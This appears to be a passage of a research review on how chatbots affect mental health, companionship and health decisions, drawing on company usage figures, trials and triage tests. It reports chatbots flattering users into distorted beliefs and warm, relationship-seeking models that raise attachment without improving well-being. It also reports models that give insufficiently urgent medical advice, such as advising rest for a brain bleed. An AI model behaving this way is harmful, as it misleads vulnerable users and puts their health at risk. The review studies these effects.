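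| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, the last row corresponds to 1.2 million people. Not all of them are emotionally dependent, because "potentially heightened" attachment is a much looser description than OpenAI's example of a worrying pattern, which is an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Adding the three rows together would double-count users who show more than one sign.

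It is also hard to turn a weekly rate into a yearly one. The yearly rate would still be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal intent every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people every week. The actual rate must lie somewhere between, and OpenAI could find it by counting distinct users over a longer period. The user base also keeps growing, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million a week in February 2026. At the October rate, that would mean 1.35 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though the rate may well have changed since.

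Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has mostly counted conversations instead of people. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the user was seeking things like interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. The study excluded very short role-plays and requests to write stories. Claude is open only to adults and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic role-play, so the figures for a companion chatbot would presumably be very different.

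Affective conversations can be a small share of all conversations even if most users have them. If every user had 35 conversations a month and one of them was about a personal problem, just under 3% of conversations would be affective, but 100% of users would have had one. Anthropic's 2.9% is therefore compatible with surveys in which a third of people report using AI for emotional support.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their personal lives in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. This is higher than the earlier figure but does not show that emotional use doubled, because Anthropic was now counting requests for personal guidance, of which 26% were about careers and 11% about money. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, or about 1.6% of all conversations.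 In 22% of the guidance conversations, the user mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to counting people in serious trouble than either of these studies, which did not set out to do so. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and roughly one in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning they could leave the user with a distorted picture of the world. The second rate is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms, whereas this study counted conversations that might mislead a user, even one in good mental health.

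Anthropic has not published a figure for suicide comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%. It describes a classifier, a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner with helpline details, but does not report how often the banner is triggered. That rate would be a poor estimate of how many users are suicidal because, according to Anthropic's protocol, the system also responds to fiction with significant themes of suicide and to users who want to help someone else. Responding to these cases is sensible for a banner, since showing a helpline number to a novelist does little harm.

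Automated counts, like surveys, depend on how the instructions are worded. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations worth examining.

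### Why rare signs are hard to count

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. The earlier example of a million users, 1,500 of whom (0.15%) showed signs of suicidal intent, assumed 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and more than four in ten alarms were false. If specificity were 99% instead, almost nine in ten would be false.

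| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal intent | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| No such signs | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are correct, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags only one in a hundred unaffected users, but there are so many of these users that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Counting alarms would therefore give a rate of 1.13% of users being suicidal, more than seven times the true rate.

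A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this. If f is the share of users flagged, the true share p is

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, p = (0.011335 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the correct value. But because nearly all of f consists of false alarms, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the company assumes a specificity of 99% when it is really 98.9%, the corrected estimate is 0.26%. If it is really 99.1%, the estimate is 0.04%.

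Having people review the alarms is a better method. If clinicians checked a random 1,000 of the 11,335 and found that 119 were genuine, the company could estimate the number of correctly flagged users to within about 17%. But reviewing alarms provides no information about the cases the detector missed. In this example, 150 missed users are among the 988,665 unflagged ones, and a reviewer would have to check about 6,600 accounts on average to find one.

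The more messages a user sends, the more likely a detector is to flag at least one by mistake. Suppose a detector checks each message separately and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. A user who sends 50 harmless messages in a week then has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A per-user rate therefore depends heavily on how the company combines the results for each user's messages.

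OpenAI did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity with the October figures, or explain any correction for errors. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, so a different figure next year would not necessarily mean that users' mental health had changed.

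### Distress and its causes

Even if all these counts were exact, they would not show that chatbots caused any of the distress. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of US high-school students had considered attempting suicide. At that rate, any popular service that lets teenagers type freely will receive messages about suicide, however well it responds.

Low numbers also don't prove that chatbots are harmless, because the companies' detectors pick up only what people reveal. Someone whose chatbot has agreed for two months that he has discovered a new law of physics may write cheerfully and confidently, and never mention that he has stopped going to work.

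In the surveys, chatbot users were often struggling. In the English data, after adjustment for other characteristics, students who often felt lonely had 1.58 times the odds of using AI for support compared with students who did not, and those who had ever harmed themselves had 1.39 times the odds of those who had not. American users were also more likely to have recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. The obvious interpretation is that people look for help because they feel bad, as the compensation hypothesis would predict. This is especially plausible for self-harm, because the question covered the student's whole life, so some episodes must have happened before the student used a chatbot.

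Loneliness is more ambiguous, since a student might have become lonelier after months of confiding in ChatGPT. OxWell's data cannot show which came first, because students reported their loneliness and their past year's chatbot use in the same sitting. The survey did not collect identifiable data, so the researchers cannot go back to the same students a year later.

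## What companionship with a chatbot does to well-being

Researchers who survey the same people again months later, which OxWell cannot do, can at least see whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. If they also randomly assign participants to different chatbots, they can measure the effect of the chatbot itself.

The results of long studies and short trials of chatbot companionship are closer than their headline findings suggest. The long studies, which follow people who chose to use chatbots for company, tend to link that use with lower well-being, while the short trials mostly find that well-being hardly changes.

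### Following users for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for twelve months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as chatting for company.

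Folk and Dunn's findings on whether loneliness precedes chatbot use or follows it depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

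In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being the more stable trait, which a few months of chatbot use should change less. This is plausible, but testing two measures also gives researchers two chances of finding something, and Folk and Dunn themselves call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The main confounder is anything that makes a person both feel isolated and talk to a chatbot more, such as a slowly developing depression. Folk and Dunn checked for major life events and found that a breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so breakups are probably not the confounder.

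The study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, published in September 2026, estimates the size of the link. They surveyed 1,182 American adults and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. They scored how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for company, and how much they confided in them. The results are standardised coefficients, meaning the number of standard deviations one quantity shifts when another rises by one standard deviation.

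Zhang and colleagues found only an indirect association between heavy chatbot use at the start and lower well-being a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (0.43), and people who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being at that point. Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps gives an indirect association of −0.02 to −0.03. The coefficients for the direct association were −0.03 or −0.04, and none was distinguishable from zero.

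The path through human contact is about as small. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and well-being rose by about 0.14 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of that time. The product is about −0.024 standard deviations, which would be roughly a third of a point on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

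In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for somewhat over a quarter of the link between chatbot use and well-being, too little to support their conclusion that it mainly explains the link. After they accounted for in-person contact, an association of −0.06 remained between intensity of chatbot use and well-being, more than twice as large as the part that ran through contact. The remaining association was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but this does not show that it is zero. Even the part attributed to contact may arise because people with less in-person contact use chatbots more.

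Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they no longer had active accounts on the recruitment website. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could only correct for differences they had measured.

Both studies average over people with very different social lives. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. But *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Chinese study of severely lonely college students in which using the companion chatbot Replika eased loneliness after one, three and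 five months. Dunn considers it unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, which seems right given these results.

### Before and after on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used existing Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, so their study did not depend on people agreeing to answer a survey. They found 3,451 users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

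For comparison they took three other groups: people who discussed general-purpose chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who never posted about AI assistants at all. They matched users who had looked similar beforehand and then applied a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison users)

If posts expressing loneliness rise from 10 to 14 per thousand among Replika users and from 10 to 11 per thousand among comparison users, the estimated effect is 4 − 1, or 3 extra such posts per thousand. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected everyone on Reddit in the same period.

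Yuan and colleagues found increases in the Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, as well as in their expressions of grief and attention to relationships with other people. Of the 18 companion users they interviewed separately, some described emotional validation and a safe place to practise social skills, and some described over-reliance and withdrawal.

The method cannot correct for events that affected only the Replika users at about the time they joined. A man may download Replika because his wife has just died, and his posts would grow sadder whatever the chatbot said to him. Such losses could explain the rise in grief. Joining a forum about a companion chatbot is also different from starting to use one. Someone may have used Replika for months before the "before" period ended, and joining a forum where others talk openly about loneliness may change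 what people write more than what they feel.

Another pair of natural experiments avoids the problem of timing because the companies chose when the chatbots changed. De Freitas reports an analysis of Reddit posts before and after Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Users reacted badly to both changes, but the Replika users showed more sadness and more language indicating poor mental health. The deterioration was concentrated among people who had described the chatbot as a partner. This is good evidence that losing a companion can hurt, but it leaves open whether having the companion had been good for them, since people also grieve for things that did them good.

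### Close to the chatbot, and about as lonely

The November 2026 study *Self-Expansion Through AI* used a single survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. It statistically sorted them into five profiles based on five measures, including how practical their motives were, how close they felt to the AI and how much they attributed feelings to it. The profiles ranged from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Practical and emotional use went together, and people could form the most intimate bond without believing that the AI had a mind.

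People with more intimate bonds with AI reported a much stronger sense of care, closeness and belonging, but their loneliness hardly differed from that of people with less intimate bonds. The first result is partly built in, because feeling close to the AI helped determine who was classed as having a more intimate bond. The second has at least two possible explanations. Lonely people may be drawn to intimate bonds with AI that then relieve some of their loneliness, in which case the two effects could offset each other in a single survey. Alternatively, the bonds may have no effect on loneliness, and loneliness may have no bearing on who forms them.

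### A trial with an adjustable chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues removes self-selection by giving people a chatbot whose manner they did not choose. All participants talked to the same open model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied its relationship-seeking. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking, then scaled it by a factor λ and added it to the model's internal state. The model was warmest and most personal at λ = +1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The trial used five levels: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

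A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style in the middle of a conversation, the style of models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's style shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and the replies remained coherent.

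In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation, with about 400 at each level. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again after a month without the model. About 91% of those who began the four-week trial finished it, which is unusually high for an online study of this length.

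The table compares the two relationship-seeking levels with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
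| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the model for problems and advice | +2.7 points |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (mood, anxiety, general well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

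In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, about half because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell and about half because ratings of the cold models rose.

Even at the start, the warmest model put people off somewhat. Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at the moderately warm level, λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28 and the trend was upwards, so ordinary chatbots were already approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

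Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about two points a week, while the feeling of being understood fell by nearly as much, so attachment did not develop as it would in a deepening friendship. Both changes were faster with relationship-seeking models.

At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, which took a little time, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used it only once. The goodbyes are weaker evidence of attachment than they may seem, because people are polite to machines, and overall participants said goodbye to the cold models about as often as to the warm ones.

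Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the model more while liking it less, and 23% fitted this "dependency" profile. That figure means little on its own, because wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would have shown both by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One more person fitted the profile for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a rise from about 21% to 25%. For relationship-seeking models combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. The profile describes the direction of people's ratings over four weeks and does not show emotional dependence that crowds out the rest of someone's life.

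None of this had a detectable effect on participants' health. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects of relationship-seeking in either direction. Participants felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points, but that gain also shrank over the month.

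The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect than the warmth of the model. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy had improved and those who discussed their feelings had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to bring a benefit rather than causing harm. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the single-session group, so that comparison is less reliable than the others.

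The trial also lacks a comparable group that used no AI during the month, so its null result applies only to warm chatbots versus cold ones. This comparison matters most to a provider. The trial shows that a chatbot's warmth setting changes how attached people become, with no measurable gain in well-being to offset it.

### Games, voices and strangers

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did compare a companion chatbot with a non-AI activity. It assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Social health, loneliness and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.25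 after adjusting for starting scores. It could easily have missed effects of the size that the longer studies report.

Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who badly wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike said that it had affected their relationships with family and friends more. This part of the study is observational, because nobody assigned participants to see Replika as humanlike, and the effect on relationships is self-reported. In a follow-up four weeks later, which De Freitas summarises, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, which counts against the claim that companions are inherently addictive.

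In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 participants used ChatGPT for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial alongside an analysis of more than three million real conversations. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People usually cite the finding that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialised less. But participants chose how long they spent on ChatGPT, so on this point the trial has the same weakness as a survey, because lonely people may have talked for longer. People who were lonely at the start did tend to do worse.

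Phang and colleagues report that voice was associated with better well-being once they controlled for time spent with the chatbot. This finding also needs care, because a pleasant voice may lead people to talk for longer, and controlling for something the treatment changes can hide a real effect or create a false one. Like the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this one had no group without AI.

The conversation data are perhaps more useful than the trial. Most users in the sample wrote about practical or fairly neutral things, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so an average over all users is very poor evidence about this small group. Phang and colleagues found them by tracking people who were among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature on any given day.

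In a third comparison, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall in loneliness at around 9%.

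Metko notes in a summary of the trial that both the chatbot and the fellow student reduced negative mood compared with journaling. After the two weeks, the human pairs were more than twice as likely as the chatbot users to keep writing.

De Freitas points out that the human pairs had an advantage because they met in person before they began, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another first-year student can also become a friend, introduce others and come to lunch. These are real benefits of people, but they mean the trial compared a chatbot with the start of a possible friendship more than with texting itself.

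Some trials have found that companions help. In experiments that De Freitas co-authored and reviews, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. These findings conflict less with the UBC result than they seem to, because the experiments measured how people felt straight after talking, while the UBC study measured loneliness after a fortnight. De Freitas also describes a six-week trial, which he also co-authored, in which students with a companion app became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. That app was designed to support well-being, and the comparison group got nothing in its place.

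### A chatbot built for therapy

The clearest benefit comes from a product designed to treat illness. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Dartmouth College's Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants either to a waiting list or to Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks.

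The Therabot group improved more than the waiting list on depression, anxiety and disordered eating, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the average fall in symptoms among users with depression is 51%. (Dartmouth gives the number of participants as 106, which appears to be the Therabot group alone.)

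Therabot accounts for only part of the 51% fall in symptoms. People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved somewhat in four weeks anyway. If symptoms in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20%, for example, Therabot's contribution would be about 31 percentage points. A waiting list is also a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the therapy's content from the effects of daily attention and expecting to get better. It also does not show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or a well-written self-help book.

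This result does not contradict the null result of Kirk and colleagues, because Therabot's users all had symptoms, while most members of the public have no depression for a chatbot to reduce. Heinz and colleagues distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which can be very engaging but which, they write, nobody has trained or evaluated for treating clinical symptoms. A company that cites Therabot as evidence that its own companion is good for people is relying on a trial of a different product.

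### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

Self-selection alone could produce the pattern in the observational studies. Suppose the correlation between loneliness and chatbot use is 0.2, because lonely people look for company, and the correlation between loneliness and well-being is −0.5. Even if chatbots have no effect on well-being, use and well-being will then show a correlation of 0.2 × −0.5, or −0.10. That is several times the size of the indirect associations that Zhang and colleagues report. They adjusted for well-being at the start, which removes much of this problem, but not for changes during the year. Losing a job in month six, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more.

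Trials have the opposite weakness, because participants spend very little time with the chatbot. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues asked for twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, or between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes in total. The Replika trial required at least three and a half hours over three weeks. By contrast, the survey participants in *Self-Expansion Through AI* reported an average of about five and a half hours a week, a figure raised by the heaviest users, and had kept their companion for about 19 months. If harm takes months of heavy use to develop, these trials could not have detected it.

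People in trials also use a chatbot because they are paid to. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial earned £12 an hour, picked topics from a menu and talked on weekdays. The effect could be much better or much worse for a woman who has spent a year shaping a Replika character into the partner she wants. A trial estimates what would happen if typical adults used a chatbot in a set way, but a regulator mostly wants to know how chatbots affect the people who choose to use them.

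Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. About 800 people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a relationship-seeking model. If 40 of them had become worse by a full standard deviation, which is a serious decline, and the other 760 had not changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.05 standard deviations. That is at the edge of the confidence interval, so the trial could have reported no effect. Kirk and colleagues say that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may face direct harm.

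The two studies differ mostly in emphasis. Zhang and colleagues' indirect associations of −0.02 to −0.03 would fit inside Kirk and colleagues' interval of −0.05 to +0.05. The units are not the same, because Zhang's figures are per standard deviation of engagement and Kirk's compare warm models with cold ones, but neither study provides evidence that companionship changes the average adult's well-being by much. Neither provides much information about the heaviest users, for whom the evidence is poorest and the reasons for concern are strongest.

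A better trial would recruit people who already use companions heavily and pay a randomly chosen half of them to cut down. Zhao and colleagues ran a trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, which shows that such a design is practical. A trial with companions would have to run considerably longer. If losing a companion causes grief, as the Reddit evidence suggests, people who stop would probably feel worse for the first few weeks even if stopping was good for them.

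### The missing trials of minors

None of these trials was designed to study minors. Kirk and colleagues admitted people from the age of 18, the youngest person in the Replika trial was 18, and the Therabot trial enrolled adults. The UBC participants were in their first semester at university, so any minors among them were nearly 18. The long-term studies by Folk and Dunn and by Zhang and colleagues also followed adults. But a survey cited by De Freitas found that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion.

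These trials therefore do not estimate how a companion chatbot affects a fourteen-year-old's well-being. Adults showed no average loss of well-being after a few hours of conversation, but a provider cannot assume the same of teenagers. The findings on attachment are more likely to apply to them. If a warmer model makes adults more attached without making them better off, it would be surprising if teenagers were immune. The DSA requires providers to assess foreseeable effects on minors as well as proven ones.

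A trial with teenagers could avoid the ethical problem by reducing a chatbot's relationship-seeking instead of increasing it. With consent from the teenagers and their parents, researchers could give the modified version to half of a group of existing users and compare the two halves' sleep, mood and time with friends over several months.

Age limits offer another way to measure the effect of companion features. Where a provider switches these features off for everyone under 18 and checks ages properly, users a few months under 18 will differ from those a few months over in little except their access. Comparing the two groups would come close to a randomised trial. However, it would measure the effect only at 18, and a thirteen-year-old may well respond differently.

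## What happens when people ask chatbots for health advice

Chatbots' medical advice is easier to study than their companionship because doctors can agree on the right answer before anyone asks the question. Researchers can then compare the chatbot's recommendation with that answer. Less often, they also check what people do with the recommendation.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 American adults surveyed in June used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. According to KFF (2026), 29% of American adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

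In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited in *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

These surveys are American, but the numbers in Europe are probably large too. ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. If 15% of them also used it to decide whether to see a doctor, that would be about 18 million people.

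### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

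The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were the patient, choose an option and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. Separately, the researchers gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

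| | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | about 69% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | not reported | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. Chatbots were therefore no better than a web search for deciding what to do, and worse for working out what was wrong.

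More than half of the loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. Out of 100 scenarios, the models alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. About 26 of those successes were lost because the chatbot never named a relevant condition when talking to a person, and at least 34 more because the person left it out of the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

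Even when given all the facts, the models recommended the wrong course of action 44% of the time, so better communication would not have solved everything. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether this will benefit users, because scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted the results in their study. For some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The participants were also not ill or frightened, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did.

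### Where one conversation went wrong

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant received advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

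The second participant had read that the headache was sudden but presumably did not know that this was the most important detail. Without it, the description looks more like a migraine. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began and learned the missing detail. The participant had no medical training and little reason to question the advice about the dark room. GPT-4o's advice was also at fault, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign even when it comes on slowly.

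In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

Chatbots could recover much of this by asking questions, but they often don't. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models patient descriptions that were too vague to act on, and only 19.0% of the replies prioritized asking for more information. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this share to 33.5%. Most of the other replies went straight to advice, usually to arrange a non-urgent doctor's visit. Users might not mind the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued a chatbot that asked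 for context, even when this delayed its answer by several turns.

### Tests of triage

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, such as telling someone with a heart attack to book an appointment. Over-triage is advice that is too urgent, such as sending someone with a cold to hospital.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely reported test. ChatGPT Health is a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have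 gone to an emergency department. It overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

The 51.6% error rate (33 of 64 answers) is based on only four cases covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

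Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on one version of each of the 60 cases. With the original wording and multiple-choice format, the models under-triaged the same four emergencies in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to choose one letter for the same rewritten cases, it was 21%.

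The 50% figure makes the free-text errors look more alarming than they were. In every one, the scorers had classed the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the two cases that gave symptoms but no measurements, the typical advice was to be seen the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, it also included checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if they were high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered 20 of 23 safe, and disagreed with the original study's judgement that the asthma case required an emergency department. So the figure is high partly because conditional advice fits poorly on a four-point scale. But frightened patients, like the scorers, have to turn that advice into a single decision, and some will probably choose the less urgent reading.

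Two larger tests cover more illnesses. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 527 cases with a clear answer. Hua and colleagues scored their 11 models on 269 descriptions in which patients revealed their symptoms in stages.

| Test | Models | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergencies | 64.8% of non-urgent cases |
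| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, free-text answers | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% of emergencies, about 10% of all cases | about 12% of all cases |
| Linzmayer and colleagues, free-text answers | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 14% to 36% of clear cases | 2% to 8% of clear cases |
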